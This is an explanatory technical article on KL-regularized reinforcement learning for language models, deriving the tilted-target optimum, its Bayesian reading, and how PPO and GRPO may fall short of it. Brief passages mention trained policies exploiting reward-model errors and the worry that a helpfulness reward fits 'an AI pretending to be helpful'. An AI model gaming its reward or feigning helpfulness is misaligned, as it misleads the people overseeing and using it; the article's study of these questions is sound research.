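# Do trained language models reach the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning?

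## The KL-regularized objective and its exact optimum

Reinforcement learning is a standard late stage in training a large language model. A developer first trains a network to predict text, usually fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then has it write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the network to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score, called the reward, may come from a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code. Many recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the one it started as, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Maximizing the reward minus this KL penalty is called KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

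This problem has an exact solution, a formula that gives the probability a perfectly trained model would assign to every possible answer, given the starting model, the reward and the weight of the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the objective to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, which researchers applied to language models in 2019.

Whether training reaches the solution is a separate question, and training methods differ considerably. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) sample answers and follow an estimated gradient of the objective. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the model to pairs of better and worse answers without sampling answers during training. Other methods filter the model's own answers and train it to imitate the ones that pass. Testing whether any of these methods reaches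 the optimum requires knowing exactly what the optimum is and how a model that missed it would differ.

### Distributions over whole outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output, so we can treat the model as a single distribution over complete outputs, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) does. Here "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions, means such a distribution. Let π(y) be the probability that a policy π gives to output y, and let r(y) be the reward of that output. The reference policy π_ref is the model before reward training, and the trained policy π_θ is the model after it, where θ denotes the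 network's parameters.

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·log( P(y)/Q(y) ),

with the sum running over all outputs. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters, because the average runs over samples from P. If P gives some probability to an output that Q rules out, KL(P‖Q) is infinite; an output that Q allows and P never produces adds nothing to the sum.

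*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses "reverse KL" for the direction that averages over the trained policy's own samples, as in KL(π_θ‖π_ref), and "forward KL" for the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π_θ). This usage is common in the field but not universal; *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls KL(π_θ‖π_ref) the forward KL. The reverse direction is more convenient in training because the trained policy's samples are already available. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, gives the usual estimate, which samples an answer from the trained policy, scores its tokens under both models, and sums the differences in log-probability.

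### Reward without a penalty

Suppose the developer maximizes only expected reward, the average reward of answers drawn from π. An average cannot exceed its largest value, and equals it only when all the values are that large, so the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers. If there is only one such answer, the optimal model writes it every time.

Korbak and colleagues call this outcome distribution collapse. The term also covers partial cases, in which a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs and loses diversity. The symptoms they list, from published work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, are less fluent, less varied and more repetitive text. They distinguish collapse from poor exploration and a badly chosen reward, two problems that often accompany it. Even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences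 perfectly, training would produce a model that repeats its single best sentence. An imperfect reward adds a further problem, because the few remaining outputs may be ones that exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this danger as a reason for the penalty.

The argument is somewhat weaker when several outputs tie for the highest reward. Dymetman observes that if the reward is 1 for outputs a verifier accepts and 0 for all others, every distribution over accepted outputs has an expected reward of exactly 1, whether it spreads its probability widely or repeats one answer. Maximizing reward alone therefore allows collapse but does not require it. Because all of these distributions score equally on the objective, where training ends up depends on the algorithm and its starting point.

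### Deriving the optimum

The KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over outputs drawn from π and β > 0 is the weight of the penalty. One can read β as a price: each nat of departure from the reference costs β units of reward.

To find the best π, write both terms as averages over π and divide by β:

J(π)/β = Σ π(y)·[ r(y)/β − log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ].

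Because r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket folds into a single logarithm:

J(π)/β = −Σ π(y)·log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

This is nearly the negative of a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the quantities π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Call their sum Z, the partition function, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now π* is a proper distribution, and Z·π*(y) can stand in the denominator above. The term log Z comes out of the sum, since the probabilities π(y) add to one, and what remains is

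J(π) = β·[ log Z − KL(π‖π*) ].

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximizer and the maximum of J is β·log Z.

The distribution π* is called the tilted target or the Gibbs distribution. To compute it, multiply the reference probability of each output by exp(r/β), then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. A large β keeps π* close to the reference, and a small β moves most of the probability to the highest-reward outputs. Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as a Bayesian posterior with the reference as the prior. In *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, Tan and Hong (2025) write the solution separately for each prompt x, with its own normalizing constant Z(x). They stress that the solution follows from the objective and doesn't depend on whether the training algorithm is PPO, GRPO or DPO. π* can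 therefore serve as a common reference point for evaluating all of these algorithms.

The formula requires Z to be finite, which an upper bound on the reward guarantees. An output with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability under the target, however high its reward. The target depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so a β of 0.001 with rewards between 0 and 1 gives the same target as a β of 0.01 with rewards between 0 and 10. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing the penalty coefficient by the reward scale. Values of β from different papers are comparable only after that division. Some papers write exp(βr), where β is the inverse of the penalty weight.

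Dymetman also concludes that within any set of policies, such as those a given network can express, the policy with the highest J is the one with the smallest reverse KL to the target, KL(π‖π*).

### What a nearly optimal score leaves open

Subtracting J(π) from its maximum gives the shortfall identity:

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves this result for single decisions, with 1/η in place of β. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states it for sequences of decisions, where the KL distance adds up along the path. Liu concludes that a policy whose objective value is within ε of the best is within ε/β of the optimal policy in KL.

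That guarantee is loose when β is small. At β = 0.001, a shortfall of 0.01 in J leaves the policy 10 nats from the target. The policy then gives its own answers about 22,000 times the probability that the target gives them, in the geometric mean. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, this averages a hundredth of a nat per token, so the difference may not be visible in any one word. A benchmark probably wouldn't reveal it either, because the standard error of accuracy on 1,000 questions is already about 0.0095 for a model that is right 90% of the time. A training curve that has flattened near its ceiling is therefore weak evidence that the policy reached the target.

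The value 0.001 is realistic. GX-Chen and colleagues describe it as commonly used, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives it as the KL coefficient for a 32-billion-parameter model. In that run the developers also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which moves the target. If training fully converged before each replacement, n rounds would produce a tilt of exp(n·r/β) relative to the original model. Lambert reports that many recent recipes for reasoning and for agents drop the penalty, which leaves no tilted target to compare with.

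### A worked example

Let the reward be binary and let the reference model answer a certain question correctly 10% of the time. Every correct answer gets the factor exp(1/β) and every wrong one the factor 1, so

Z = 0.9 + 0.1·exp(1/β).

To get a target that is right 90% of the time, the odds of a correct answer have to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Hence 1/β = log 81 ≈ 4.39 and β ≈ 0.228. Z is then 0.9 + 8.1 = 9. Dividing by Z makes each correct answer 81/9 = 9 times as probable as under the reference, and each wrong answer one ninth as probable. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.9·log 9 − 0.1·log 9 ≈ 1.76 nats, so J is 0.9 − 0.228·1.76 ≈ 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the reference itself.

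| β | Target is right | Factor on each correct answer | Factor on each wrong answer | KL(π*‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 0.228 | 90% | 9 | 0.11 | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 9.996 | 0.0005 | 2.298 |
| β → 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 2.303 |

As β shrinks, the KL divergence from the reference levels off at −log 0.1, about 2.30 nats, because a model that is right one time in ten needs at most a tenfold increase in the probability of each correct answer. In the limit, the target becomes the filtered distribution, which is the reference policy conditioned on the answer being correct. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for each prompt by setting the probability of every wrong answer to zero and dividing the remaining probabilities by the reference's chance of being right. One could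 sample from it without training by drawing answers from the reference and discarding the wrong ones.

Dymetman proves that, of all distributions that are always correct, the filtered distribution is the closest to the reference in KL. The KL penalty selects it only in the limit as β approaches zero. At β = 0, all fully correct distributions score the same. At any positive β, the unique optimum is the tilted target, which still gives wrong answers some probability. In the example with β ≈ 0.228, KL(filtered‖target) is only log(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, and it shrinks to zero with β. But KL(target‖filtered) is infinite at every positive β, because the filtered distribution gives wrong answers zero probability and the target does not. KL(π_θ‖filtered) is also infinite for any network that gives every output some probability, so it cannot serve as a training loss.

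A single β also gives different target accuracies for different questions. At β = 0.228, the target accuracy is 45% for a question that the reference model gets right 1% of the time and 98.8% for one that it gets right half the time. Dymetman makes the corresponding point about models of different strength and would rather specify the desired accuracy and calculate β from it.

At small β, the reverse KL to the target mostly measures residual errors and is rather insensitive to lost diversity. In the example, suppose there are ten correct answers, each with a 1% chance under the reference, and let β be 0.001. A collapsed policy that always gives the same one of the ten is log 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the target, and its shortfall in J is 0.0023. A varied policy that keeps all ten answers in their original proportions but is wrong 1% of the time is about 9.9 nats from the target. At β =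 0.228 the order reverses, with the collapsed policy about 2.4 nats away and the varied one 0.07. Dymetman reaches the same conclusion about small β with a set of five possible outputs, where a policy that is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on one answer is closer to the target than a 93%-correct policy that keeps the reference's proportions.

### Two properties that can be tested

Computing KL(π_θ‖π*) for a real model is hard, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Ratios avoid the problem. For any two outputs, Z cancels, and as GX-Chen and colleagues show,

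log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

If the two rewards are equal, the last term disappears, so equally rewarded outputs keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference, whatever the value of β. If the reference makes one correct proof fifteen times as likely as another, so does the target. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* states the same property for whole groups of outputs: within each reward level, the target keeps the reference's conditional distribution. A trained model that has shifted probability from some correct answers to others therefore doesn't match the target, even if its accuracy does.

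The formula for π* also gives

log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) = r(y)/β − log Z.

The log-ratio of target to reference is a linear function of reward with slope 1/β. In the worked example it is +2.20 for every correct answer and −2.20 for every wrong one, and the difference of 4.39 is 1/β. Both log-probabilities in the ratio can be computed for any text, so the slope can be checked from answers to a single prompt without knowing Z. The slope is the same for every prompt, but the intercept varies.

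The equal-rewards test is weaker than the slope test, because an untrained copy of the reference passes it, as does a policy tilted with the wrong β. If a policy's log-ratio is linear in the reward with slope 1/β and no scatter across all outputs, the policy is the target, since the requirement that probabilities add to one fixes the intercept. A binary reward has only two levels, and any two points lie on a line, so the slope test then measures only the gap in log-ratio between the levels and the scatter within each. The required slope is extreme when β is very small. For β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 has to change the odds between two outputs by a factor of roughly 10⁴³.

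### Three ways to miss the target

A trained policy may fall short of π* because its network cannot represent it. This is the representation gap, which Dymetman calls the misspecification gap. The difficulty comes from generating text token by token. Under the filtered distribution, the correct probability of the next token is the reference's probability multiplied by the reference's chance of finishing correctly after that token and divided by its chance before the token. For example, an opening line that raises the reference's success rate from 10% to 20% should become twice as likely. To match the target exactly, a network would have to encode such success rates for every partial answer, and Dymetman cites proofs that for some quite simple verifiers, no standard language model can do this.

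The optimization gap is the distance that remains because training ends before finding the network's best parameters. Noisy gradients, local optima and a limited number of steps contribute to it. More training or a better schedule can in principle close this gap, but neither lets the network match a target it cannot represent.

Objective mismatch is a different kind of failure, in which the update rule optimizes something other than J. It is easy to introduce by accident. *Probe with Participation Trophies* warns that differentiating a log-ratio on sampled tokens does not in general give the gradient of the KL divergence. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask what weighting makes the gradient exact when the samples come from an older policy. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO may have estimated the forward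 KL where its designers intended the reverse. They also show that a forward penalty has a different optimum, with π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add to one. In the worked example, with β still 0.228, a policy at that optimum answers correctly about 80% of the time instead of 90%. Longer training would only bring the policy closer to the wrong distribution. The test of equal rewards would not reveal the error, because correct answers keep their relative probabilities under this optimum too. The slope would reveal it, because the gap in log-ratio between right and wrong answers is 3.59, while the tilted target requires 4.39.

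## Reading the optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for the tilted target has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add to one. Here the hypotheses are outputs, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and π* is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues argue from this match that fine-tuning with a KL penalty approximates Bayesian inference. If this also holds for trained models, one could predict much of a model's behaviour from its reference policy and reward alone.

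### The argument

The derivation needs an event to condition on. Korbak and colleagues introduce a binary "optimality variable" O and stipulate that, for an output y,

p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)).

They set β = 1 and assume that the reward is never positive, so that the right-hand side is a probability. With π_ref(y) as the prior, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)) / Z, where Z = p(O = 1).

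This is the tilted target. Here Z is the probability that an output drawn from the reference is "optimal", which statisticians call the evidence. For example, if r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that y is inoffensive, then Z is the share of the reference's outputs that are inoffensive, and the posterior is the reference conditioned on the output being inoffensive.

Variational inference avoids computing Z by searching a manageable family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. It does this by maximizing a lower bound on log Z. For any policy π,

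log Z = log Σ π(y)·[ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)) / π(y) ]
≥ Σ π(y)·log[ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)) / π(y) ]
= E[r(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref).

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The last line is the KL-regularized objective J at β = 1. For any other β, replacing r with r/β turns the bound into J/β. This is the evidence lower bound, and by the shortfall identity it is below log Z by KL(π‖π*). Raising J therefore tightens the bound, and training is variational inference with the policies the network can express as the variational family.

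Assuming that rewards are negative loses no generality. Levine (2018) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that subtracting the maximum from any reward that is bounded above gives an equivalent problem.

### Control as inference

The argument has an older source in control theory. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, consider a system that follows "free" dynamics q without control. A controller can replace q with another distribution p over trajectories, and aims to minimize the sum of KL(p‖q) and the expected cost R of the states the system visits. The minimizer is q·exp(−R)/Z, where Z is the normalizing constant, and the minimum is −log Z. Substituting π_ref for q and −r/β for R gives the tilted target. Kappen and colleagues credit this class of problems to papers by Todorov from 2007 to 2009,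 and show that it includes a method Kappen published in 2005.

Their experiments also show that the solution can be hard to compute even when its formula is known. In a block-stacking task, exact inference for four blocks, six locations and eleven time steps needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a standard approximation, quickly solved the instances with four locations but failed to converge on larger ones. A slower approximation found a correct plan every time.

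Levine gives the general version, with an optimality variable at every step, and identifies a problem with it. If the environment responds at random, conditioning on success changes the environment's probabilities as well as the policy's, so the resulting policy is based on overly optimistic odds. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses each half the time, and β = 0.1. The posterior weights are exp(5) ≈ 148 for the sure reward and 0.1·exp(10) + 0.9 ≈ 2,204 for the gamble, so the posterior probability of gambling is 94%. Levine fixes this by holding the environment at its true probabilities and optimizing only the policy. The gamble's weight is then exp(0.1/0.1) ≈ 2.7, and the agent takes it less than 2% of the time.

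When a model writes a single answer, the posterior over whole trajectories is the same distribution as the optimum of KL-regularized training, because the only effect of picking a token is to add it to the text. For agents that query a search engine or talk to people, the two distributions are in general different.

In *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025), control as inference is a special case of active inference, a theory that represents an agent's preferences directly as a prior over its observations.

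### Modelling and inference

According to Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit of the Bayesian reading is that it divides fine-tuning into modelling, which means choosing a target distribution, and inference, which means approximating it. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. For a dialogue system that must never curse, a developer can instead choose the original model's distribution with all outputs that contain curses removed. Inference can be done by training a network or by changing how an existing model generates text, for example by discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again.

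The division helps diagnose problems. If a fine-tuned model is repetitive, either the target was repetitive or training failed to reach it. In the first case, better optimization will make the model worse.

Korbak and colleagues also claim that KL-regularized reinforcement learning works because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward. They call their argument a double dissociation. Reward maximization without the KL term degrades a model's text. Generative distributional control, which minimizes the forward KL to a target and is not equivalent to reward maximization, gets results comparable to those of KL-regularized training. On their view, "reinforcement learning" is just a redescription that happens to fit one of the divergence-minimization methods.

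Generative distributional control shows that one can pursue such a target without maximizing a reward. The claim that unpenalized training causes degeneration is weaker than it was in 2022. Lambert presents a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with β = 0, in which the verifiable reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated, and calls this a healthy shape. Those curves do not track diversity, so the model may have lost some, but the run hardly shows the degeneration that the argument depends on. The double dissociation compares objectives, so even if it is entirely correct, it does not show how close to π* any particular run ends.

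Some alignment researchers who replied to the argument doubted that collapse is a flaw. They said that the best action is usually not random, and that a developer who wants ten different answers should reward diversity directly, because closeness to web text is a poor substitute. They saw the KL penalty as useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to stay accurate. Others answered that no reward model should be trusted completely, so the prior should keep some weight. Both sides can accept that π* maximizes J while disagreeing about whether J is worth maximizing.

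### What the reward is evidence of

With a binary reward, the event O = 1 can be read as a grader approving the answer. If we subtract 1 from the reward, so that correct answers get 0 and wrong ones get −1, the grader passes every correct answer and a fraction exp(−1/β) of wrong ones. The target is the reference conditioned on this approval. In the earlier worked example, the grader passes 1 in 81 wrong answers, and Bayes' rule gives the same target accuracy as before, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/81) = 0.9.

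A learned preference score is harder to interpret as evidence. A typical reward model learns scores whose differences predict which of two answers a person will choose. This training does not make exp(r/β) the probability of any observed event. "People prefer this answer" is not a single well-defined event either. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests making the Bayesian reading hold by asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. If β = 1 and the estimates are accurate, the target is then a true conditional distribution.

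The word "posterior" can also mislead. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that posteriors of this kind bear no general relation to what an agent should believe given its data. In its example, one action gives a reward of 1, another gives either +2 or −2 every time (the agent does not know which), and the rest give slightly less than 1. Given enough rounds, the agent should try the uncertain action once and then stick with whatever is best. But the inference formula exponentiates the uncertain action's average reward, which is zero if both cases are equally likely. With ten actions, a uniform prior and β = 0.1, an agent following the formula selects that action about once in 200,000 tries.

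This criticism does not affect π* when the reward is a known function, such as a verifier's output. It matters more when the reward is a learned score. Because that score is also a single number, an unfamiliar answer that the reward model scores as mediocre gets the same weight as one that annotators have repeatedly found mediocre.

The Bayesian argument doesn't determine β either. Dividing the log-likelihood by β counts each piece of evidence 1/β times, whereas ordinary inference counts it once. If the reward is already a log-probability, β = 1 is the right choice, and β = 0.001 treats one judgement as a thousand independent judgements that all agree. For other rewards the scale is arbitrary, and so is the strength of the evidence. Lambert recounts that the first paper on RLHF for language models did not hold β constant. The researchers picked a target KL divergence from the prior in advance,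 and a controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. The weight of the evidence therefore depended on the training run.

When developers replace the reference with the updated model, as DeepSeek did, each new round counts the same evidence again. In the worked example, a second perfect round would raise the accuracy from 90% to 99.9%. This is a valid update on evidence only if the second round uses a new grader whose errors are independent of the first one's. A reward model used twice repeats its errors, and an answer that it overrates by δ gains an undeserved factor of exp(δ/β) each time. Rounds that use independent evidence about different properties combine correctly, in any order, if every round reaches its target. If one falls short, its errors become part of the next round's prior.

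### From the optimum to the trained model

By algebra, π* is the posterior for this prior and this likelihood. Whether a trained model equals or approximates that posterior depends on the representation gap, the optimization gap and any objective mismatch. Calling the training "variational inference" does not establish that the model is close to the posterior, because every policy, including the untrained reference, yields a valid lower bound, however loose. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the representation gap.

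Hubinger and colleagues need the stronger claim because they propose to use language models as predictors of the world and steer them by conditioning. They want to know whether RLHF produces a conditioned predictor or something else, such as an agent with goals. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that it produces a conditioned predictor. They write that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice.

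They have reservations about that condition. They cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty did not increase true reward compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. They doubt that the formal result covers early stopping, but suspect the difference may not matter much in practice.

It probably does matter for the posterior reading. In the same experiment, the penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward (the score that training optimizes) than the early-stopped runs at the same KL. The tilted target has the highest reward of any policy at a given KL from the reference, so the early-stopped models are not the tilted target for any value of β.

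Hubinger and colleagues also point out that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning often settle on one successful way of answering and neglect others that are equally good, which is called mode collapse. The exact posterior would not do this, and they treat it as a hint that less visible departures may exist. Even exact conditioning would leave them with an ambiguity, because a reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" about equally well. The exact posterior would keep both, in proportions that depend on the reference and that nobody knows for a real model. An approximate posterior might settle on either one.

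Korbak and colleagues describe their proposal as preliminary. It does not explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and it offers little help in choosing hyperparameters such as β.

### Sampling from the posterior without training

If the target is a posterior, one can also sample from it without updating the model's weights, so no network has to represent the whole target. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built on proprietary models, whose weights outsiders cannot update. It runs N copies of the agent in parallel. At selected steps, a separately trained value function estimates how well each run will end, and the runs are resampled based on these estimates, so weak runs tend to disappear and promising ones tend to be copied. With an exact value function, the weighted collection of runs converges to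 π* as N grows.

They tested it on simulated online shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and Minecraft-style crafting (TextCraft). The scores below are average rewards. For the two methods that use 15 runs, only the best run counts.

| Task | Underlying model | Single run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
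| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

In the last row, the method does worse than plain best-of-15. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's short, confident runs gave the value function too little variety to learn from, so it discarded good runs. On SciWorld with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 25 runs were enough to beat the same model's published score after GRPO training.

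These results are good for a search method, but they do not measure closeness to the posterior. Keeping the best of 15 runs is different from drawing one run from π*, and the value function is a simplification that predicts ordinary expected reward with β set to 1. Hwang and colleagues also fold the environment's responses into the policy, which brings back the optimism that Levine warned about. That optimism is acceptable in their method because it chooses among completed runs and may keep those in which the environment happened to respond favorably. A trained policy has to act before it knows how the environment will respond, so in a random environment KL-regularized training could not, even in principle, reach the distribution that this sampler approaches.

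## What PPO and GRPO updates converge to

If PPO and GRPO followed the exact gradient of J, every small enough step would bring the policy closer to the tilted target. PPO approximates that gradient with several kinds of error. GRPO in its standard form follows the gradient of a different objective and would miss the target even with perfect optimization.

### The gradient of J

Written as a sum over outputs, the objective is

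J(π_θ) = Σ π_θ(y)·[ r(y) − β·log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) ].

The parameters θ enter twice, through the probabilities that weight the average and through the logarithm inside it. Differentiating the logarithm contributes −β·Σ π_θ(y)·∇log π_θ(y), which equals −β·Σ ∇π_θ(y). This is zero, because the probabilities always add to one. What remains is

∇J = E[ ( r(y) − β·log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) )·∇log π_θ(y) ].

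Each sampled answer pushes its own probability up in proportion to its reward, less β times its log-ratio to the reference. By the shortfall identity, J equals a constant minus β·KL(π_θ‖π*), so, as GX-Chen and colleagues show,

∇J = −β·∇KL(π_θ‖π*).

Gradient ascent on J therefore moves the policy in the same direction as gradient descent on the reverse KL to the target. At the target, the expression in the inner brackets equals β·log Z for every answer. The gradient of each answer's log-probability then gets the same weight, and because the probabilities must add to one, these gradients average to zero.

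The log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The log-ratios of earlier tokens do not depend on the current token, so they drop out of its gradient. Each token's gradient is therefore weighted by the reward minus β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer. If a token commits the model to text the reference would rarely write, the penalty on that token covers all of that text.

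### Proofs for a table of probabilities

The convergence theorems concern policies with one free parameter θ(y) per output, where π_θ(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study such tables with exact gradients. They add to the reward an entropy bonus of weight τ, which favours spread-out policies. KL regularization is a version of the same problem, since

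E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ r(y) + β·log π_ref(y) ] + β·entropy(π).

Their result therefore covers J if we set τ = β and add β·log π_ref(y) to the reward, although the constants change.

Mei and colleagues prove that gradient ascent converges to the optimum for tabular policies, even though J is not a concave function of θ. The gradient is at least as large as a positive factor times the square root of the shortfall, so it cannot vanish before the optimum. The shortfall shrinks at least as fast as exp(−Ct) in the number of steps t, for some constant C > 0. Without the entropy bonus, it shrinks only like 1/t, and they prove that this rate cannot be improved.

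The constant C matters. For a single choice, each step shrinks the error in the parameters by a factor of 1 − ηβ·m, where η is the step size and m is the smallest probability that the policy gives to any output. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens give 10^5000 possible outputs, so m is at most 10^−5000. Convergence is certain, but the guaranteed rate is too slow to show that any run that could finish would get close to the optimum.

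A small β makes the guarantee weak even with only two outputs. Suppose the reference gives them equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.001. The target's log-odds are 1/β = 1,000. With a step size of 1, a million exact gradient steps raise the policy's log-odds only to about 14.5, because the gradient shrinks along with the probability of the worse output. The reverse KL to the target is then about 0.0005 nats, so the policy is close to the target by that measure. But the slope test would show a log-ratio difference of 14.5 between the two outputs, compared with 1,000 at the target.

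The natural policy gradient avoids this slowdown by measuring the length of a step by how much the distribution changes, rather than how much the parameters change. For a table, the update becomes

θ(y) ← θ(y) + η·[ r(y) − β·log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) ].

Each step of exact natural policy gradient multiplies every output's log-ratio to the target by 1 − ηβ, up to a shared constant, however improbable the output is. Cen and colleagues (2020) analyze this method for general decision problems in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*. If training starts from the reference policy, every intermediate policy is a tilted distribution with a larger effective β than the final one, so stopping early would be equivalent to using a stronger penalty. The early-stopped runs in Gao and colleagues' experiment did not behave this way, so they did not follow the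 exact natural gradient.

In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) extend results on exponential convergence to policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, up to normalization. They assume that the features can express the regularized value of every action, up to a baseline for each state. They analyse a continuous flow rather than finite steps.

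Transformers meet none of these conditions. Their outputs share parameters, so raising the probability of one answer changes that of many others. Useful changes to different answers can cancel in the shared parameters, so the gradient can be zero before the model reaches the target. The theorems also assume exact gradients, whereas training estimates them from sampled answers. Suppose the one correct answer has probability 10^−9 under the reference, its reward is 1, all others get 0, and β = 0.01. The target gives that answer nearly all the probability. Yet ten million draws from the reference have only a 1% chance of producing it once, and until it appears, no sample provides a signal to favour it.

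Training can be slow from a poor starting point even with exact gradients. Mei and colleagues give an unregularized example with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% was close to optimal after 100 steps. One that started at 1%, 5% and 94% first moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

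### How PPO departs from the gradient

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) notes that RLHF with PPO adds the KL penalty to the reward. With fresh samples and accurate advantages (estimates of how much better an answer did than expected), PPO's first update on a batch follows the gradient of J on average. Later updates on the same batch and PPO's shortcuts for reducing noise introduce errors.

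PPO takes several steps on each batch to save computation. It corrects for the change in policy by multiplying each token's advantage A by the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to its old one. It then maximizes

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%. This prevents large jumps but drops some samples from the gradient. Clipping does not by itself move the point where training comes to rest. There the old and new policies coincide and ρ is 1, which is why Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, leave it out of their analysis. It can still affect whether a run gets there.

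Reusing samples creates a bias that clipping doesn't remove. An exact correction needs the ratio of the whole answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, that ratio is about 21,000, and a few answers dominate the average. Shah and colleagues explain that implementations therefore use ratios for single tokens, which vary less but don't give the exact gradient. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that when the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, the usual code applies no ratio to it, so the penalty is an average over an outdated policy.

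PPO also trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come. Subtracting this prediction as a baseline reduces noise. Even a bad prediction adds no bias when used this way, because the baseline doesn't depend on the current token and so its effect on the gradient averages to zero. The gradient does become biased when the prediction replaces part of the actual outcome, as it does in the common settings of PPO's advantage estimator. A value function that underrates an unusual but correct line of reasoning will then steer the policy away from it.

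Many implementations also divide advantages by their standard deviation. If the penalty is already part of the reward and the whole batch shares one divisor, this only changes the step size. If the penalty is separate, the division rescales the reward but not the penalty, which changes r/β and therefore the target.

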